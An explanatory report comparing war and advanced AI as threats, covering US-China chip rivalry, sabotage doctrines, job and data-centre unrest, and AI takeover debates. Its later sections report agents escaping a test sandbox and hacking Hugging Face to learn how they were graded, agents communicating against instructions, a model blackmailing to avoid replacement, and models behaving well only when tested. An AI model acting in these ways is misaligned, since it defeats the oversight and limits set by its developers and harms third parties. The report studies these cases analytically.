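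In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might be tempted to go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match humans, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Real leaders would have to decide without the numbers in the table. Some might attack because they feared the worst outcome, while others might wait because a distant and uncertain danger rarely seems worth a war.

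Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and a fairly reassuring one. For four years the United States was the only country that had them, and it knew it would lose this advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, but two cases of restraint are too few to show that leaders would always hold back.

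### Chips, and a rivalry older than AI

The United States and China fit Fearon's example only loosely, partly because each can see itself as B. American officials worry about losing their lead, which is roughly six months for the best models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. China is years behind in making advanced chips, so its leaders have reason to fear the gap will grow.

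The US government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, although not consistently. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one of the last AI chips that the American company Nvidia could still sell there. Three months later, President Trump allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. By November 2026 the best chip that China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own.

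Chinese companies can also rent chips that they aren't allowed to buy. New American rules issued on 16 November require overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their users, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rules also make it harder to sell chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which buyers might divert them.

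Chip controls are an attempt to prevent a shift in power without a war. They are far cheaper than fighting, but they risk retaliation. In October 2025, days after the United States extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce. Chip controls could also make China feel more like B, if its leaders conclude that they will fall further behind every year.

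AI did not create the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States banned almost all trade with China from 1950 to 1971, and during the Cold War it and its allies kept a list of technologies they would not sell to communist countries. The dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949. If AI disappeared, the two governments would still disagree about Taiwan and would probably still restrict exports of chips, which are also used in missiles and aircraft.

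AI adds a reason to think that falling behind could be permanent. It has also made Taiwan more valuable, since factories there make most of the world's advanced chips. But this does not clearly make an invasion more likely, because fighting could easily wreck the factories and cut off a supply both countries depend on.

### Sabotage as a substitute for war

A state in B's position might be able to stop its rival without a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

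Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would have reason to stop a rival's AI project whether or not it was going well. If the rival succeeded in building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, it might be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. No state would try to build superintelligence, because each would know that others would intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in this position, and that it could be stable if governments made clear what they would attack and in what order, let others see into their data centres, and built them far from cities.

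*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting an AI model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. States have sabotaged each other's weapons projects before without starting a war. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it replaced the machines fairly quickly.

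In Fearon's example, easy sabotage makes war less attractive but makes smaller hostile acts more attractive. Suppose that B can stop A's project by sabotage, at a loss of 2 to itself. B then keeps its 50% chance of winning a war and can expect between 38 and 58 from a peaceful deal, so it has little reason to fight. But sabotage would be worth the loss even if A's AI were going to lower B's chance of winning only to 45%, a change far too small to justify a war. B might sabotage one project after another, and any of these attacks could provoke a war if A retaliated.

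*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several objections to MAIM. The threat works only if the people running AI projects believe in it, and some may not. It would also probably be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep changing what a rival can build. A long standoff might produce more dangerous AI, since each side would want systems that strongly favoured it and policed its opponents. But the paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

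A state would also struggle to know when to act. Its spies would have to judge how close a rival was to superintelligence, perhaps from little more than a data centre's electricity use, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. They could be wrong, as American intelligence was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend openness about data centres partly for this reason, but it would also show an attacker where to strike.

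Other proposals are meant to make sabotage unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks, and to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. In the example, if better defences kept B's chances at 40% instead of letting them fall to 20%, B would no longer be certain to gain by attacking first.

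### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs. The two governments even used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called them the "AI Dialogue".

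Some people compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Trump was also reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

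Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But requiring human involvement would not have prevented most of the mistakes in the Iran war, since people approved those strikes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two sides still disagreed about chips and export controls.

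A hotline can help with one of Fearon's two causes of war. If an AI agent built by an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But a call can't solve the other, the commitment problem, because it can't stop either side from using a future advantage. The talks include no promise to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

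In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that more than 1,300 AI workers have called for a slowdown, and that people inside the Trump administration responded by asking, "What about China?"

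In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown. The Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk. Amodei's plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), includes having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from the rules.

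The question about China is reasonable. If the American lead is six months, a single pause of 60 to 90 days that Chinese companies did not match would use up a third to a half of it. But if both countries slowed down and could check on each other, neither would gain a sudden advantage, so neither would have the reason to attack that Fearon describes.

China may be more willing to discuss arms control for AI than people in Washington assume. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Chinese officials seemed more interested in it than in arms control for nuclear weapons or missile defence, because they knew they were behind. That suggests their interest could fade if they caught up. Compliance would also be hard to check, since inspectors can count chips in a warehouse but can't easily see an improvement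 in the software.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

AI could also cause conflict within countries if it takes people's jobs or makes a few people much richer than everyone else. The best historical test of whether labour-saving machines can cause violence comes from the English countryside in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had been one of the main winter jobs for farm labourers until farmers began using machines for it. Labourers smashed the machines, burned hayricks and sent farmers threatening letters signed with the made-up name "Captain Swing".

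Labourers had other grievances, including poor harvests, meagre poor relief and the loss of common land. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tried to find out how much the machines mattered. They used old newspaper advertisements for farms and farm equipment to identify which parishes had threshing machines before the riots, then compared the results with records of about 3,000 incidents. Parishes with machines were roughly twice as likely to have unrest.

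Farmers might also have bought machines in places where labourers were already troublesome, so Caprettini and Voth looked for something unrelated to unrest that led farmers to adopt the machines. Early threshing machines worked best on wheat, which grows well on heavy soils. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and also more riots. This is good evidence, although wheat-growing areas may have differed in other ways. Labourers there might, for example, have had less winter work even without the machines.

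How much unrest the machines caused depended on what else people had to live on. Unrest was less likely where labourers could find other work nearby, and the machines had a larger effect where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families used.

The rioters killed nobody, but courts had 19 of them hanged and sentenced about 500 to transportation, mostly to Australia. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the direct impact of such revolts is often short-lived. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after these riots, and considered the labourers the most successful machine-breakers of the century.

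### Is AI costing enough jobs to cause unrest?

By the spring of 2026, AI had not caused job losses anything like the loss of winter threshing. The clearest sign of damage was among young people. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University found from American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. Rising interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain part of the difference.

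In March 2026, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but it did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people. Anthropic has an interest in the result, though its chief executive has repeatedly warned of large job losses. Economists in Denmark, where detailed records cover the whole workforce, had found almost no effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. AI has become much more capable since these studies, so they are a poor guide to its future effects on work.

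People may also blame AI for job losses it didn't cause. Jedlička argues that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Companies can encourage this blame by attributing layoffs to AI, which may sound better to investors than admitting that sales are poor. AI could therefore provoke a lot of anger even if it causes few job losses.

Such anger usually leads to votes and strikes rather than riots. In a 2021 study of 13 western European countries, the political scientists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract that limits how studios can use it. The strike was a conflict, but it fits this report's definition of harmony because the two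 sides settled it without violence.

AI could make the next dispute harder to settle for two reasons. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than farm labourers were. He also imagines society dividing into people whose income depends on AI and people it has pushed aside. Political identity could then line up with economic interest, as party once lined up with race and religion in the United States. Jedlička expects countries with strong welfare systems and protection for workers to cope better, which fits what Caprettini and Voth found about alternative work. Unrest over jobs therefore depends partly on policy, and governments could reduce it without slowing AI.

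### Protests over data centres

Data centres have caused more open opposition than job losses have. They use a great deal of electricity and sometimes water, and they create few permanent jobs, so they burden their neighbours while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Data Center Watch, an American project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents helped to block or delay in about three months of 2025. That December, more than 230 environmental and other groups asked Congress to halt construction of new data centres nationwide.

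Towns have also fought over power stations, motorways and wind farms, so many disputes over data centres are not a new kind of conflict. They also don't closely follow party lines. In Data Center Watch's first report, 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed local projects were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Campaigning together may even make neighbours who vote for different parties dislike each other less.

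A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". The same month, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Nobody was hurt in either attack. OpenAI had also locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 because of a threat to its staff.

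These attacks are serious, but they are a tiny part of the political violence and threats in the United States. Violence against technologists is not new. Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs because he thought industrial technology was destroying human freedom. Someone with similar views today might choose AI as the target, so some attackers of AI companies might have attacked something else if AI didn't exist.

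### Conflicts that only AI could have caused

The attack on Altman's home may be an exception. Prosecutors say the man they charged had written that AI threatened humanity with extinction. It is hard to think of another product that would give someone the same motive. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. State B in Fearon's example also acts before its rival's AI exists. In both cases, mistaken predictions about AI could cause as much violence as correct ones.

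The argument over how fast to develop AI also has no earlier equivalent on this scale, and the sides don't match the usual political camps. So far they have argued in letters, speeches and draft laws. Many hunger strikers and protesters outside AI companies have wanted the same thing as some of the companies' employees.

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should decide how armies use AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models to spy on Americans or run weapons without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that a company that makes missiles doesn't tell the government how to use them, and the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products as a "supply chain risk". That summer, Pentagon officials told The New York Times that they had stopped using the company's tools in Maven, the targeting system. But the National Security Agency was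 still testing Anthropic's Mythos model because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

Governments and weapons makers have usually quarrelled about prices and delays, but in this case the company was trying to limit what its customer could do with a general-purpose system after delivery. The dispute was peaceful, and the two sides were arguing it in court. The conflicts that AI has created so far have done little physical harm. The most dangerous conflict over AI, between the United States and China, is much older than AI.

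## Is AI only a tool of human conflict, or could it become a party to it?

The rivals in the disputes over chips, jobs and data centres are all people, and so are the officers who choose targets and the campaigners who order deepfakes. If that never changes, AI can worsen human conflict but can't be a threat separate from it. Many who fear AI more than war expect it to become a party to conflicts, with aims that no person gave it.

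### The case that AI is only a tool

People who see AI only as a tool usually argue as follows:

1. AI has no aims of its own.
2. Any harm it does therefore comes from the aims of the people who build and use it.
3. The danger is therefore human.

Feffer (2026), in *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?*, compares AI with Donald Trump. AI systems have lied, schemed and trespassed in recent tests, but Feffer argues that Trump has already done what people fear from a hostile AI, by lying, cheating, taking over democratic institutions and declaring wars. Feffer writes that "AI can't be blamed for creating the environment in which it operates." He traces its faults to the human writing it learned from, and its makers' carelessness to a race for profit and military advantage.

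Twentieth-century dictators killed tens of millions of people, and no AI has done anything comparable. But an AI is no less likely to seize power just because people can too. Nor does the fact that humans build AI guarantee that they will control it. Feffer himself thinks it conceivable that AI agents could plot to take over the world.

The journalist Carl Franzen is also more afraid of people who use AI to hurt others than of AI itself. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with other AI systems. The first argument is weak, because plenty of intelligent people have been cruel. The second is better, but it works only if some of those other systems are powerful and reliably on our side.

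The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the view of AI as a tool most fully, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their view is partly a description of AI today, partly a prediction and partly advice. Some readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected this reading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

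The essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ disastrously from what people want, by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. Before anyone trusted an AI system with important decisions, it would have to prove itself on minor ones, and a system that took orders too literally would fail there. This is a good reason not to fear a stupid machine with great power, but it is less reassuring about a machine that can detect when it is being tested, since it could behave well only during the tests.

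Thompson (2026) asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal in this sense. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that Thompson accepts that its economic effects have looked normal so far but fears dangers that even its developers can't foresee. They reply that governments should prefer resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, to a single barrier such as a ban on releasing certain models. Resilience works whether or not AI has aims, since a hospital that secures its computers is safer from both human hackers and runaway agents.

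### How AI could get a goal that nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system towards whatever scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes two ways this training can produce the wrong goal.

Training can give an AI system a goal its developers did not intend, for two reasons. The first is that the score the system is trained to maximize only approximates what the developers want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The second is that the system learns a goal that matches what the developers want only during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels where a coin always lay at the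 far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far end anyway.

Neither system was a danger to anyone. The danger is supposed to come from what Goldstein and others call instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A system working on a cure for a disease can't finish if someone switches it off, so it might resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death or hate people.

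The most famous version of this worry imagines an AI that is told to make a million paper clips and turns the solar system into equipment for checking its count. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* acknowledges that such arguments have flaws, partly because today's systems seem much more human than the people who devised the arguments expected.

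*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of AI going rogue contradicts itself. A truly general intelligence would notice that a command had become absurd and would question it, as people do. According to the essay, language models can't do this because they only continue a story that someone else began. It interprets one of Anthropic's tests, in which a model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced, as an example of a model continuing such a story.

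That argument may be right about language models, but it is more about blame than danger. A system that continues a story about a rogue AI while connected to a power station could do as much damage as one that intended harm. People of great general intelligence have also devoted their lives to absurd aims without questioning them. To count as a party to a conflict, an AI needs to keep working towards an outcome that nobody gave it, in many different situations, and to get round the people who try to stop it, but it doesn't need to be conscious or responsible.

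### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hundreds of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. Later reports described other cases in which agents had used an old wiki to communicate with one another, despite instructions restricting this, and had attacked a software repository. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) cites headlines reporting that Anthropic's systems had broken into computers at three organisations.

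The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to score well on a test. OpenAI had created the pressure to score well, but presumably nobody there wanted the agents to attack another company. The incident therefore contradicts the tool view's second premise, that harm comes from the aims of builders and users. It gives less reason to doubt the premise that AI has no aims of its own, because the agents were pursuing a task that people had set, though by means that people had not allowed, and there is no sign that they wanted anything beyond the test. Klare goes too far in treating the incident as evidence that superintelligent AI would have "its own aspirations and preferences".

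Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what the agents did and why. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the break-in a major warning shot in *the hugging face attack surprised me*. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers have mostly seen a failure of alignment, while security specialists have seen a company that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan side more with the security specialists, arguing that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, although controlling more capable agents will need new research.

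They also admit that in their 2025 essay they paid too little attention to what could go wrong during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This matters for their argument about trust because the agents did their damage during the tests that were supposed to come before anyone relied on them.

Kapoor and Narayanan find it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. But even if some agents were good at hiding, the public would hear mainly about those that were not. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment. If people can contain a system only while they are cleverer than it is, better safeguards will not work forever.

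Even if OpenAI's carelessness fully explains what happened, it doesn't follow that the danger is human conflict. When a company neglects a dam and it bursts, people are to blame, but the flood isn't a conflict between people. Those who see AI as only a tool often confuse human responsibility with human conflict. People could be responsible for everything AI does, and AI could still threaten a society whose members had no quarrel with one another.

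### Three warnings and the replies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called that estimate "not unreasonable" in a television interview (quoted in Ball, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*).

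Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto that November by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a takeover as he defined it, AI systems with goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

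*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives Christiano's estimate for the coming year. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the cumulative risk over three years would be about 27%. This is not directly comparable with Hubinger's estimate, because people could survive a takeover.

These numbers are judgements by people who know how companies train AI, as there is no record of past takeovers to base them on. Ball objects that journalists have treated AI developers as the natural authorities on its effects on the world and have let the industry set the terms of the debate. That is a fair complaint about the coverage, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

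Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, replies in more detail. He expects developers to improve AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go. For instance, he expects people's own AI assistants to filter out attempts to manipulate them with AI, as email programs filter spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks this can't work indefinitely, because keeping a superintelligent system safe would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of errors for a century.

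*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments of LeCun, Yampolskiy and many other guests on a popular podcast into premises, then compared their reasoning. The two men agreed about what AI can do now and agreed that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. More broadly, optimists and pessimists about extinction seldom disagreed about present facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result helps explain why the Hugging Face incident changed so few minds, since both sides could accept every detail of it and still expect different things to happen next.

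### Would people and AI be able to keep the peace?

Even if AI had aims that clashed with ours, both sides might prefer a deal to a destructive war. Goldstein applies Fearon's reasoning about bargaining between states to people and AI, and concludes that a peaceful deal would be harder to reach and keep. The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?* says his paper appeared in *AI & Society*.

Goldstein assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can plan around our decisions, and are about as powerful as humanity. People could switch off much weaker systems, while much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain with us. War in his sense could therefore happen only while AI and humanity have similar power. That period might be short, since he also expects AI to improve very quickly.

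Goldstein doesn't assume that AI systems have a government. They might fight like rebels in a civil war, or as a swarm of identical agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that copies of an AI can work together against a restriction, but they all had the same task. Systems from rival companies might have nothing in common except not being human, and some might help people. Goldstein suggests building many different kinds of AI to make it harder for them to work together.

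His first cause of war is disagreement about who would win. Suppose again that two sides are dividing something worth 100, and that each would lose 10 by going to war. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and no deal can give 60 to both. A deal is impossible when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%.

People might underestimate an AI's strength because they have never fought one, can't see how it reaches its decisions, and have only test scores to judge it by. Some may refuse to believe that it could fight at all. If people and an AI were dividing something worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, people who were certain of winning would expect 90 from a war and so would offer the AI at most 10. An AI with a better than one in five chance of winning would expect more than that from fighting.

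But people can study AI in ways that no general could ever study an enemy, by copying a system and running it through thousands of simulated crises. The results would be misleading if the system recognised the tests and behaved differently, and Goldstein cites research in which language models already showed considerable awareness of their own situation. Better testing should still reduce this cause of war, even if it can't remove it.

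Goldstein's second cause is growth in AI's power, which creates Fearon's commitment problem. People might attack before AI grew stronger, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in ability would be especially dangerous. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps came from how researchers scored their tests, so AI's growth may be smoother than Goldstein fears. An off-switch also raises the commitment problem, because an AI that agreed to one would give up much of its power to enforce the rest of the deal.

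The comparison with states is weakest here, because a declining state usually can't stop its rival from growing except by attacking it, whereas people build each new AI and could decide not to. But that decision falls to competing companies and governments, and few of them want to stop alone. Human rivalry would therefore be partly responsible for a war with AI that began this way.

The third cause would worsen a war already under way. Enemies often limit their wars by not crossing obvious lines, such as a river or the use of poison gas. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war.

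| | The other side limits its war | The other side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| You limit your war | You get 0.4 | You get 0 |
| You wage total war | You get 0.3 | You get 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But if the chance that the other side will hold back is *q*, a side gets 0.4*q* on average from fighting a limited war and 0.1 + 0.2*q* from total war. Holding back is better only if *q* is more than one half, so each side needs to think that the other will probably hold back too.

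Between states, shared conventions can create that confidence. Goldstein doubts that they would work with AI, which has no cities or civilians for us to spare in return for ours, and whose data centres may be inside human cities. This is a real difficulty, but he may exaggerate how alien AI would be. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and know our conventions well. Human armies have also had all of these conventions available and have still bombed cities and massacred civilians.

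Goldstein's proposals for preventing war between humans and AI include limiting how fast AI improves, granting AI systems property rights so they can trade with people, and even giving them their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Property or territory would give AI more to lose from a war, but also more resources to fight with. In a remark quoted by The Debrief, Goldstein says that fighting becomes rational for AI when it controls enough resources to outweigh our ability to shut it down. These two proposals could therefore backfire by bringing AI to that point sooner.

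People might also start the war. Goldstein worries that political leaders could blame AI for unemployment and attack it to distract the public, as some governments have attacked minorities or neighbouring countries. AI would then be a party to the conflict, but the cause would be scapegoating, which is much older than AI.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control of their societies without a war or a plot. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, rulers could manage without most of their citizens. A firm would save money by replacing staff, and a minister might make fewer mistakes by following AI's advice. Each step might seem sensible, but together they could leave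 people with little say in how their societies are run.

Oil offers a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue don't depend much on their citizens' work, and they tend to be less democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries also have much political influence without doing paid work. Strong institutions may therefore protect people whose work the economy no longer needs, though no country has tested this with nearly its whole population in that position.

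Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, worries less about AI rebelling than about people rebuilding their work around it. Today's agents are very capable but unreliable, which makes a sudden takeover unlikely. Making them reliable will mostly mean this kind of rebuilding, which Waymo did on a small scale when it began its driverless taxi service in sunny suburbs with simple roads.

Employment figures so far show little sign of such a change. If it came, it could be mistaken for harmony, because there would be no fighting and there might be plenty of food. Galtung might have called it structural violence. Competition would speed up the change, because a company or army that kept people in charge might lose to one that didn't. But convenience alone might be enough to bring it about.

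### AI in a world without human conflict

If every war and political feud ended tomorrow, a company could still train a very capable AI with a harmful goal that nobody noticed. But peace would deprive the AI of many ways to pursue that goal, because there would be few weapons to take over and no hostile factions to recruit or set against each other. Division helped Hernán Cortés capture the Aztec capital in 1521. He had about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule, and a united Mexico would have been much harder to conquer.

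Peace could also make people less careful. People who trust one another might trust an AI that didn't deserve it. If the whole world relied on the same system, its faults would appear everywhere at once. On balance, AI would probably be less dangerous in a peaceful world than in ours, but it would still be dangerous.

Suppose humanity had been united before anyone built advanced AI. Nobody could have objected to slowing down by citing competition with China. Feffer recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic technology. The Soviet Union, which was behind in the race, refused. A united humanity would have had no such race, and OpenAI might have taken the precautions that Kapoor and Narayanan say it neglected.

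Some carelessness has nothing to do with rivalry, however. Around 1930, chemists developed CFCs as a safe gas for refrigerators. Nobody realised until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers had wanted to make money by selling better refrigerators, and they would have done the same if countries had no armies. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

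A united humanity would probably build AI more slowly, but it could still misunderstand what it had built. Whether that led to disaster would depend on whether people could correct the mistake in time, which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about. CFCs did their damage over decades, and people remained in charge while they corrected the mistake. If an AI failure were equally slow, unity would be a very good defence. If AI took control from people within days, unity would help only if it had made them cautious beforehand.

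### Could AI bring people together?

In 1987 Ronald Reagan told the United Nations that the world's differences would quickly vanish if people faced a threat from another planet. Social psychology gives this hope some support. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and colleagues divided 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups were soon raiding each other's cabins, and shared meals only led to food fights. The hostility faded when the researchers created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply.

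The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The historian Gina Perry found that the staff had encouraged the boys' hostility, and that a similar camp the year before had failed because the boys refused to turn on each other. Outside the experiment, Covid-19 threatened everyone, but within months Americans were divided by party over masks.

Worry about AI crosses party lines for now. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Later surveys suggest much stronger fears. Franzen reports one from September 2026 in which 64% of Americans thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. The pollster is aligned with the Democrats, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel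 Moran have also proposed a bill, described by Klare, that would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down dangerous systems quickly.

Agreement like this may not last. In the late 1990s roughly half the supporters of each American party thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did. Leaders' statements probably contributed to that split, and President Trump now calls both climate change and the danger from AI a "hoax". If Republican voters follow him, fear of AI could divide the parties too.

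Unity against AI could also be dangerous. A government that united its citizens by teaching them to hate machines would be creating the kind of scapegoat that Goldstein fears. A common task is a better basis for cooperation than a common enemy. The best example is probably the eradication of smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on it during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. But the Soviet Union was also secretly turning smallpox into a weapon. Rivals will find it even harder to resist making AI more dangerous, because AI can bring them wealth as well as military power.

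## Which threat do forecasters rate as greater?

Forecasters have estimated the risks from AI and war on the same scale several times since 2022. Some estimates rate war as the greater threat and others AI, depending on how far ahead the forecasters look, how many deaths they count as a catastrophe, and who is forecasting. The most recent estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) between 19 May and 10 June.

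### Ten per cent out of fifteen

The survey counted an event as a global catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That would now mean more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, so it would not count.

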